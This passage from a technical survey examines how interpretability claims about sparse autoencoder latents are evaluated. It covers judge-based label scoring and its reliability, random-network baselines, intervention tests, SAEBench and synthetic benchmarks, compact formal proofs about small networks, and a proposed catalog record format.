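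| "Click here to get the file" | 1 | No |
| "The dataset was lost in a fire" | 0 | Yes |
| "She poured the tea" | 0 | No |
| "The train left at noon" | 0 | No |
| "Add two cups of flour" | 0 | No |
| "He scored in the last minute" | 0 | No |

If any activation above zero counts as active, the judge is right about four of the five active texts and four of the five inactive ones. The usual score, balanced accuracy, averages the two shares:

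$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\right) = 0.80$$

A judge that guesses at random gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. Averaging the accuracy on the two groups matters because they often differ in size. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests typically have 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones, so a judge that always said yes would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

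### One label, several scores

The score depends on what counts as active. In the protocol of *DLM-Scope* (2026), for example, an activation threshold determines the right answers. If the threshold in the test above were 3, only the first three texts would be active, and the judge would be right about all of them. It would also be right about five of the seven inactive texts, and the score would rise to

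$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{3} + \frac{5}{7}\right) \approx 0.86$$

The label, the latent and the judge's answers are all the same as before.

The choice of texts affects the score even more. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right about each text, a score from ten texts has a standard error of about 0.13, so two tests of the same label could easily give 0.7 and 0.9.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored roughly 250 latents in each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure each time, and calculated the intraclass correlation:

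$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. The rest comes from the same latent getting different scores. By convention, a value below 0.5 means poor reliability and a value above 0.75 means good reliability. These are the results for Pythia 160M:

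| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random draw of active examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But drawing new examples from the same collection does not change the latents, yet the ten with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists would.

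The average score over many latents is much more stable. In the same experiments, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four very different text collections. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed an average label score for one Gemma Scope dictionary five times, with a new random seed each time, and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. So an average label score can measure a dictionary fairly precisely but provide little information about any one entry. This is a problem for a catalog, because people usually look up single entries.

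The effect of changing the judge is less clear, since van der Ben and colleagues used the same judge throughout. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time, and that its scores correlated with those of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81 to 0.94. This suggests that recent judges mostly agree on which labels are better. Older judges could differ noticeably. On the same Neuronpedia tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.812.

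Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their scoring with several random draws and report the ICC. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, and the labeling model. Neuronpedia's records already include some of this, such as the labeling model and the text sample.

### A rule that never reads the label

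*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a program could score well without reading the label. Chen studied 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of 500 latents in Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 dictionary, `8-res-jb`, and found that the number of marks in a text indicates whether the text is active. In active texts, Neuronpedia's software marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the peak. In inactive texts it marks random tokens, but it sets their number by counting all the active tokens in the active texts, including the weak ones. As a result, inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

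A simple rule can exploit this. The rule is given the number of marks in each inactive text and classifies a text as active if it has any other number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges that had read the labels. Chen then tried a rule that doesn't use this number and classifies a text as active if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the test. On 500 new latents, this rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

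Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive texts had the same pattern of marks. The first rule then scored 0.499, about the same as guessing, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. That judge had apparently been using the labels rather than counting marks, though nobody could have known this from its original score.

A better control is to give the judge the wrong labels. Chen did this with a commercial model, Jev, on new text cut at random positions so that the token with the strongest activation could be anywhere in the excerpt. The average correlation between Jev's simulated activations and the real ones was 0.331 when Jev was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given labels from other latents. This is strong evidence that the labels are informative, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of a latent's behavior unexplained.

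Most catalog entries probably have no score of this kind. Chen found large numbers of stored tests in only one dictionary, `8-res-jb`. Of the first 1,200 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary, 12 (1%) had any. A search of 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 more Gemma Scope latents found one test. Even if all 24,576 latents in Bloom's dictionary have a score, they are about 0.04% of the 60 million units that Neuronpedia held in 2025.

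### High scores from untrained networks

A label can be accurate even if the latent reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE and to score the labels by fuzzing.

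On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control experiment used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network can't understand language, but it still treats the same word consistently. Suppose an activation is a sum of directions $d_i$ in amounts $z_i$, and the network multiplies it by a random matrix $W$:

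$$W \sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i \,(W d_i)$$

The directions change, but the amounts don't, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause and suggest another, that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which matters more.

Many latents in the random networks responded to a single word, such as "tasks", which made them easy to label. The labeling model could still mislabel them. One latent's top three examples all contained "Stark" (Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark), but its label described nouns for people or things with authority over something.

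Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a real model, Gemma 2 2B, but kept part of the SAE random. In one version, for example, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE could learn. Their headline comparison is:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
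| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The gap in label scores may well be real, since it is larger than the noise Chanin measured for a similar dictionary. But a catalog built on largely random directions would look almost as good as a real one.

Heap and colleagues themselves point out that trained models do have more complex latents. In the later layers of a trained model, latents tend to respond to a wider range of words. This doesn't happen in a random model, and the average label score doesn't capture the difference. They also cite two earlier studies in which training did matter. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than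 from a random one.

Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment on a random GPT-2 showed that retraining with a new seed also tells the two apart. The random-network result is therefore a strong objection to using label scores as proof that an SAE has found learned features, but a much weaker objection to SAEs in general.

### Cases the label should cover

The usual scores mix a latent's strongest examples with random text, so they rarely include a case that would expose a label as too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron labeled "year 2000 and 2001" that is active only on "2000". OpenAI's test used five top examples and five random ones. The top examples would all contain "2000". If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

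$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^5 \approx 0.05\%$$

The label would almost certainly get a perfect score, even though half of what it says is wrong.

Huang and colleagues therefore wrote tests from the labels. They chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit, and the researchers put each one in a sentence to see whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for inputs that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them.

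On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the cases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the cases that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labeled "color-related words" was not active on "magenta".

The 300 labels had a combined score of 0.56 out of 1. That is far better than labels taken from other neurons, which scored zero, but low for labels that were supposed to be the best 0.6% of OpenAI's collection. Among the 300, a higher score in the original test did not go with a better result in the new one, which is less surprising given that all of the original scores were between 0.8 and 1.

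These results are for neurons and an early labeling method, so we can't infer the error rate of today's latent labels from them. Around the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) addressed part of the problem for latents by recalculating its scores on random fragments only, and concluded that its high scores were not just due to testing on the strongest examples. But random fragments still contain few rare cases.

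Tests written from a latent's label can also reveal absorption. For example, a list of words starting with L would probably include some that the general latent misses, such as "lion".

### Changing the latent

A latent can respond to exactly the right texts without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent's activation and check whether the output changes.

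Huang and colleagues did this for neurons with activation patching, using tasks the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2001 is". If a neuron labeled "years" carries the year, patching in its activation from "The year after 2005 is" should change the answer from 2002 to 2006. They found no evidence that neurons played the role their labels suggested. But a model may well spread a year over many neurons, and then patching one would do little even if its label were right. Huang and colleagues also question whether single neurons are the right units to study.

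A researcher could set latent 79085's activation to zero on the prompt "Researchers can download the". Suppose the probability of " data" falls from 20% to 12%. The researcher would then do the same to other latents that were about equally active, one at a time. If each of these changes lowered the probability by at most one percentage point, that would be good evidence that latent 79085 helps the model write about data, at least on this prompt. If each lowered it by eight points, the experiment would show only that damaging the model changes its output.

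Increasing an activation is a different test, because a large increase can push the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. The model might then write about datasets even if it normally uses the latent for something else. Researchers can partly guard against this by trying several activation strengths, including ones that occur in ordinary text.

Interventions can also reveal features that other tests miss. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a score based on the effects of changing a latent, and reports that this score explains some latents that the text-based scores don't. This makes sense for latents like the one that was active on varied text but always before an "8". A judge would find no common theme in the text, but changing the latent could have an obvious effect on the output.

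In Tan and colleagues' benchmark for AI agents, even latents chosen by experts scored far lower on steering than on distinguishing texts about a concept from similar texts that weren't about it. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a high detection score doesn't show that a latent will steer well.

### Scoring a whole dictionary

Nobody can run careful experiments on millions of latents, so researchers often test dictionaries as a whole. The standard suite is SAEBench. Besides an average label score, it includes these tests:

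- Sparse probing picks the one or few latents that best identify a known property of a text, such as its language, and measures how accurate they are.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for recognizing one profession, and checks that the model's other professions are still recognizable.
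- RAVEL uses latents to change one fact that the model gives about something, and checks that related facts stay the same.

Chanin audited the suite, starting with how much each score changes when someone reruns it on the same dictionary. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five runs, two single scores have to differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This gives the following thresholds:

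| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, newer version with 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If one dictionary has a label score of 0.84 and another has 0.85, either could be the better one. For TPP, the noise is almost as large as the score.

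Chanin also followed the scores of four dictionaries during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. The newer version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, but it still had trouble separating similar dictionaries. On several of the tests, a different one of four variants scored best in each of three repetitions of the same training experiment.

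Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation, a program chooses which features are present and how strongly, then adds up their directions. Most features belong to trees, in which a feature can appear only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Some features are common and others rare, as in language.

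They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on this data, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because real models probably have more features than any dictionary has latents. They then measured how well each latent predicted the presence of its closest true feature, using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it catches. The best type of SAE scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, which shows that the data contained information the SAEs failed to extract.

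They also found that Matching Pursuit, the type of SAE with the most accurate reconstructions, was poor at finding the true features. When they packed the features more tightly, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse.

Korznikov and colleagues got much worse results from their own artificial data. Three of four types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Their data was much more crowded, with an average of 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 for SynthSAEBench. They also measured success differently, by how close each true feature was to the nearest latent.

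No one knows which of these is closer to a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features or how strongly the features should depend on one another. Their benchmark also assumes that every feature is a straight direction, which some real features may not be. They see the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

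SynthSAEBench is now part of SAELens, so anyone who develops a new kind of SAE can test it against known answers. Lin and colleagues report that Chanin has also had Claude try on its own to improve SAEs on the benchmark. None of these benchmarks can show whether a particular entry is correct, because a dictionary with an excellent average can still contain thousands of wrong labels.

### Repeating the work

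Replication on another model tests a broader claim than the one in a catalog entry. Latent 79085 exists in only one dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers can't look for it in Qwen. They can check whether Qwen also has a latent for datasets. Finding one would suggest that the feature is common in language models, but it would not show that the label on the Llama latent is right.

Zach Goldfine's replication program, MechInterp-Replication, is meant for these broader claims. A user can start a replication by giving a coding agent a one-sentence request, and the agent can also submit the results to a shared collection. The program can run on a MacBook. Goldfine's draft replication used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

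A failed replication of this kind would be hard to interpret, because the original claim might be wrong, the smaller model might lack the feature, or the agent might have made a mistake. Comparing the program's results with replications by people would help rule out a mistake by the agent, and Lin and colleagues list this comparison among the plans. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by running it as well as reading it. Its replication tasks include several well-known results, such as how a small model does modular addition and how GPT-2 decides that one year is later than another.

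Repeating the original test on the same latent is a more useful way to check a single entry. Chen tried this with Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests. The records contained the texts and the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software. The rebuilt tests put the texts in the same order as all 2,030 stored tests, which is good evidence that they were correct. Chen found that the score Neuronpedia displayed did not match the judge's answers on 112 of the 1,001 tests in the first sample.

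The judges were harder to reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.861 when Chen ran it locally, compared with 0.812 in the stored tests, possibly because of the different software or random variation in its answers. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged half of these scores, in June 2026, so nobody outside Google can rerun it. In contrast, anyone who keeps a copy of the right version of Lean can recheck an old Mathlib proof with the original kernel.

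## Could claims about a network be proved and checked by machine?

A trained network is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed sequence of operations, so people can prove theorems about it. Some theorems hold for a whole type of network. For example, folding a normalization step into the next layer never changes the output, whatever the weights are. A theorem about one trained network has to use that network's own weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give such theorems a standard form:

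$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t) \sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \geq b$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ is an input, $l$ is the right answer, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs. If the score $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem means that the network's accuracy is at least $b$.

The proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the weights and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of that type. A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but can take impossibly long. A program that always returns 0 is fast and never overstates the accuracy, but its bound is useless. To get a useful bound in a reasonable time, a researcher has to know something about how the network works. A better explanation of the network should therefore give a shorter proof or a higher bound. This approach is called *compact proofs*, and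 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that it can grade mechanistic explanations that researchers found by any other method.

### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different seed, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy over all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million possible inputs was 99.92%.

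The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the input (5, 20, 19, 3), 20 gets about 77% of the attention and 19 gets almost all the rest, so the network outputs 20.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, including these:

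| Proof | Main idea | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Also replace the attention scores with their main pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | Also use a cheaper limit on the error this causes | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

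The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input (50, 12, 31, 7), 50 is the largest number and 7 is the last. The proof checks simpler inputs that keep the 50 and the 7 and use at most one other number, such as (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7). If the network is right on all of these, no mixture of 12 and 31 can make it wrong. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but its bound is lower because it counts the original input as wrong if the network fails on any of the simpler ones.

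The sub-cubic proof saves more work by grouping numbers that are well below the largest. According to the explanation, these numbers get little attention, so the proof can treat each one as being as harmful as any in the group could be, and often still show that the answer is right.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. For networks that read 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof gives an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes.

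Ordinary testing would still estimate the accuracy much better, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points on 10,000 random inputs. The proof instead provides certainty and a way to test the explanation. But the theorem is only that the accuracy is at least 95.3%. It includes nothing about attention or copying, so someone with a different explanation could prove the same theorem.

The result is also not yet a complete machine-checked proof, because the program uses rounded numbers while the mathematical argument is about exact ones. Gross and colleagues left this gap for future work.

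### Why unexplained noise makes the bounds loose

A proof must allow for the worst case in any part of the calculation it leaves unexplained. Suppose a calculation contains 64 small errors, each of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.8. Without information about the signs, the proof must allow for a total of 6.4. A network whose right answer leads by 3 would be safe in practice, but the proof couldn't show it.

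This happened in the largest-number networks. One simple pattern, more attention for larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of the attention scores and is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern. But the network computes these scores by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They could get a better limit by multiplying out the matrices, but a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that work.

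A proof can sometimes recover part of the loss by keeping related quantities together. Suppose the lead of the right answer is the sum of two effects. In one case the first effect is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. In another, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each effect separately gets $0 + (-1) = -1$. If the proof first moves the average of the second effect into the first, it gets $10 + (-1) = 9$. This trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

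Yip, Agrawal and colleagues met the same difficulty in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They studied a 512-neuron MLP layer in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that together the neurons approximate an integral. The actual error was 3% to 5%, but the best upper limits on the error that they could prove quickly were 48% to 70%. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, and the researchers didn't know an efficient way to show how far the resulting errors cancel.

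Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is pursuing a version of this idea. Its researchers conjecture that anything people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well from its structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the matching sampling principle.

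The estimates work well on networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Trained networks are much harder to estimate. The center's *AlgZoo* says that just matching sampling on one trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. Even then, the result would be an estimate, which can be wrong, so a proof checker could not certify it.

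### Using proofs to compare explanations

Even a loose bound can help decide between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had published conflicting accounts of how such networks work.

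Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealized network from an explanation and compares it with the real one. Suppose the right answer leads by at least 5 in the idealized network. If the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 6, the comparison doesn't show whether the real network is right, and the program counts the input as wrong.

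They tried this on 100 trained networks. An earlier explanation, that neurons treat certain groups of rearrangements alike, gave a bound of 0% for all of them. Their own explanation, that the weights represent a rearrangement as a shuffling of a few regularly spaced points, gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing the bound took about a third as long as trying every input. The bound was also 0% for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these didn't fit the explanation.

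A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it, because the bound also depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues may have made harsher assumptions than necessary when they did this for the older explanation, and they accept that it gets some things right. Intervening on the network, the more usual method, can instead seem to support a false explanation. Interventions had seemed to support the older explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network where it could not be true.

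### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how to guarantee that it works on a continuous range of inputs. The method joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount for any input in the range. To find a circuit, the method starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the guarantee still holds.

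One network tested reads handwritten digits and has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. Each circuit had to keep the right digit's logit within 2 of its value in the full network for three images of the same digit, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.01. All of the verified circuits met this standard, compared with 19.2% of those from ordinary sampling. The verified circuits were larger, with 15.8 neurons on average instead of 12.6, and took about ten minutes each instead of a third of a second. In the largest network, an image classifier with 72 filters (small pattern detectors), a circuit took about 50 minutes.

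These guarantees are much narrower than an accuracy bound over every possible input. When Hadad and colleagues let the pixels change by up to 0.05, the verified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, which is nearly the whole network, so they explain very little even with a perfect guarantee.

### Several explanations for one network

A guarantee also doesn't rule out other circuits. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example whose output always equals its second input, $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ directly. Two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Combining these also gives the right answer:

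$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

Both circuits are correct on every input, neither has a component to spare, and they have no components in common.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, which computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contains 85 circuits that each give the right answer on their own. On average, there are about 536 ways to describe all of a circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

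One neuron can have two descriptions. Suppose its activation is $x_1 + x_2$, with possible values 0, 1 and 2. The neuron is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. A description is valid only if the gates in later layers fit it too, but many combinations passed this test.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that could act as each gate. To test a match, they changed a neuron's activation and checked whether the output changed as it would under the proposed algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

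As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the circuit with the fewest components still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in them.

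Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network could use any explanation that works, without knowing which one is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics similarly has two formulations of classical mechanics with different basic quantities and the same predictions. But a catalog could contain two contradictory entries that both pass every test, and readers would have no reason to prefer either. Mathlib doesn't have this problem when a theorem has two proofs, because both support the same statement. An interpretability explanation is often itself the statement, so a second explanation can conflict with the first.

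### What would the statement be?

The theorems in this section all avoid the vaguest part of interpretability, which is defining the concepts a network recognizes. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. Hadad and colleagues also used a network that recognizes traffic signs, but they compared each circuit with the network itself, so they did not have to define a traffic sign.

Now take the claim that a latent represents sarcasm. One attempt at a precise version is

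$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,(a(x) > \theta) \text{ agrees with } S(x)\,\big] \geq 0.9$$

Here $a(x)$ is the latent's highest activation on the text $x$, $\theta$ is the level that counts as active, and $S(x)$ indicates whether the text is sarcastic. A computer can calculate $a(x)$ exactly if the record specifies the model, the dictionary and the software. Researchers can choose $D$ and $\theta$ and publish their choices, but $S(x)$ is difficult to determine.

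Researchers could define $S$ by asking people to label 1,000 texts. The claim would be precise, and a computer could check it by running the model on those texts, but the result would not prove anything about other texts. They could instead define $S$ by how another language model classifies each text. This covers every text, but the theorem would be about whether two networks agree, and the second might be wrong about sarcasm. Neither definition covers the further claim that the model uses the latent to recognize or produce sarcasm, which needs a statement about interventions.

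Precise statements are easier to write when the explanation is an algorithm. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that an explanation should satisfy, and applies them to a transformer that adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. The published explanation of that network has formulas for each step. For example, the network represents its inputs as sines and cosines at five frequencies. A researcher can compare the activations with these values after deciding how to round them, but can't do the same for a concept like sarcasm, which has no such formula.

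Many useful claims about latents don't depend on the meaning of a word. A researcher could state exactly that one latent is never active without another, or that setting a latent to zero never changes the probability of any token by more than one percentage point. Proving either claim for every possible text would be very hard. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token texts alone, so checking every text individually is infeasible.

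### What AI theorem provers could change

People designed the compact proofs described above by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the key bottleneck for larger models. AI systems that write millions of lines of Lean could try thousands of proof strategies on each network, whereas Gross and colleagues tried 102. They could also handle the tedious accounting for rounding.

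*TorchLean* (2026) provides some of the groundwork. It is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, including networks with attention. It lets people state a claim about the same network they run, which reduces the risk of proving something about a slightly different one.

The dictionaries in the catalogs might also help. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* suggests basing proofs on crosscoders, sparse dictionaries trained on several layers at once, so that nobody has to work out the structure of each proof by hand. But a dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the proof would have to allow for the worst effect the reconstruction error could have. Today's errors are so large that the resulting bound could easily be too loose to be useful.

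Better provers can't find a short proof where none exists, so if Gross and colleagues are right that small errors often cancel for no simple reason, an AI system would face the same choice between a very long calculation and a loose bound. Scale is another obstacle, since Gemma 2 2B has more than 200,000 times as many parameters as the largest-number network. Still, AI provers have improved so quickly at mathematics that it would be unwise to rule out useful bounds for larger networks.

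Claims about meaning give more reason for pessimism. A prover can't start until somebody has defined a term such as sarcasm, and a proof based on a poor definition would look just as solid as one based on a good one. AI systems could help here too, by drafting several definitions and finding texts on which they disagree, such as a compliment that is sarcastic only if the reader knows the speaker, but people would still have to decide which definition they meant.

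## Is a closer equivalent of Mathlib worth building, and what would it need?

A closer equivalent of Mathlib would store claims about models, each with its evidence and a list of the other claims it depends on. No public catalog does this yet, so drafting one entry helps show what would be needed to fill it in.

### One improved record

Latent 24074 in Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 dictionary promotes tokens such as "liness" and " clean". Neuronpedia lists its settings, but no visitor has commented on it or added it to a list. A better record could look like this:

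| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim number | C-417, version 3 |
| Model | `openai-community/gpt2`, hash `4be1…` |
| Dictionary | `gpt2-small-res-jb`, id `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, hash `9c07…` |
| Unit | Latent 24074 |
| Activation | Residual stream entering block 8, with processed weights |
| Label | "cleanliness", version 2 (version 1: "cleaning products") |
| Claim | In OpenWebText, at least 75% of the tokens on which this latent's activation is above 5 are in passages about cleaning or cleanliness |
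| Evidence | Two people read 100 of these tokens, chosen at random, and 84 fit. Of 100 tokens chosen from all the text, 1 fit |
| Kind of evidence | Human reading of random examples |
| Rests on | C-102: TransformerLens 3.0 returns the correct activation at this hook point |
| Known failures | Inactive in 14 of 20 test sentences about hygiene |

The model, dictionary, latent, hook point and text collection are real. Everything else is invented.

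A hash is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file. If a single number in the dictionary changes, the hash changes too, so two researchers with the same hash know they have the same dictionary. A hash in a paper would also show whether the results came from `8-res-jb` or Bloom's other GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. Somebody still has to keep a copy of the file, because a hash can't be used to restore it.

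The claim is narrow enough to test. If 84 of 100 random examples fit, the true share is probably between 76% and 90%, which supports "at least 75%" but not "at least 80%".

Other uses of the latent need other claims. For example, Neuronpedia gives its direct effect on the token "liness" as 0.95, and a program can recalculate that number from the weights in a moment. A claim about steering needs an experiment with a control, and Tan and colleagues' benchmark for AI agents has a sensible one. A judge model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's answers express the target concept. It does this for ordinary answers, for answers with the latent's direction added, and for answers with a random direction of the same length added. If $s$ is the average rating with the latent and $c$ is the higher of the other two averages, the score is

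$$25\,(s - c)$$

or zero if that is negative. With averages of 0.2 for ordinary answers, 2.5 with the latent and 0.4 with the random direction, the score is $25 \times (2.5 - 0.4) = 52.5$. Without the random direction, a researcher might credit the latent with an effect that any push of that size would have.

The "rests on" field would let people trace errors. Suppose someone discovers that TransformerLens 3.0 returns the wrong numbers at this hook point, so C-102 is false. A program could follow the links and mark C-417, and every claim that rests on C-417, as needing another check. It could rerun the calculated claims itself, but people or agents would have to repeat the reading tests. Lean does the whole job automatically, but a list of affected claims would still be a big improvement on searching through papers by hand.

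Nobody could write one of these records for each of the 64 million latents in Gemma Scope 2, but researchers rely on relatively few latents. A library with as many tested claims as Mathlib has declarations (308,129), one per latent, would cover about 0.5% of the 64 million, which would probably be plenty.

It would make sense to start with latents that papers cite and latents that are often active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that an average label score can hide bad labels on common latents. Suppose nine latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have labels that score 0.9, while a tenth is active on 9.1% and has a label that scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but weighting each score by how often the latent is active lowers the average to 0.54.

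### How biologists manage without proofs

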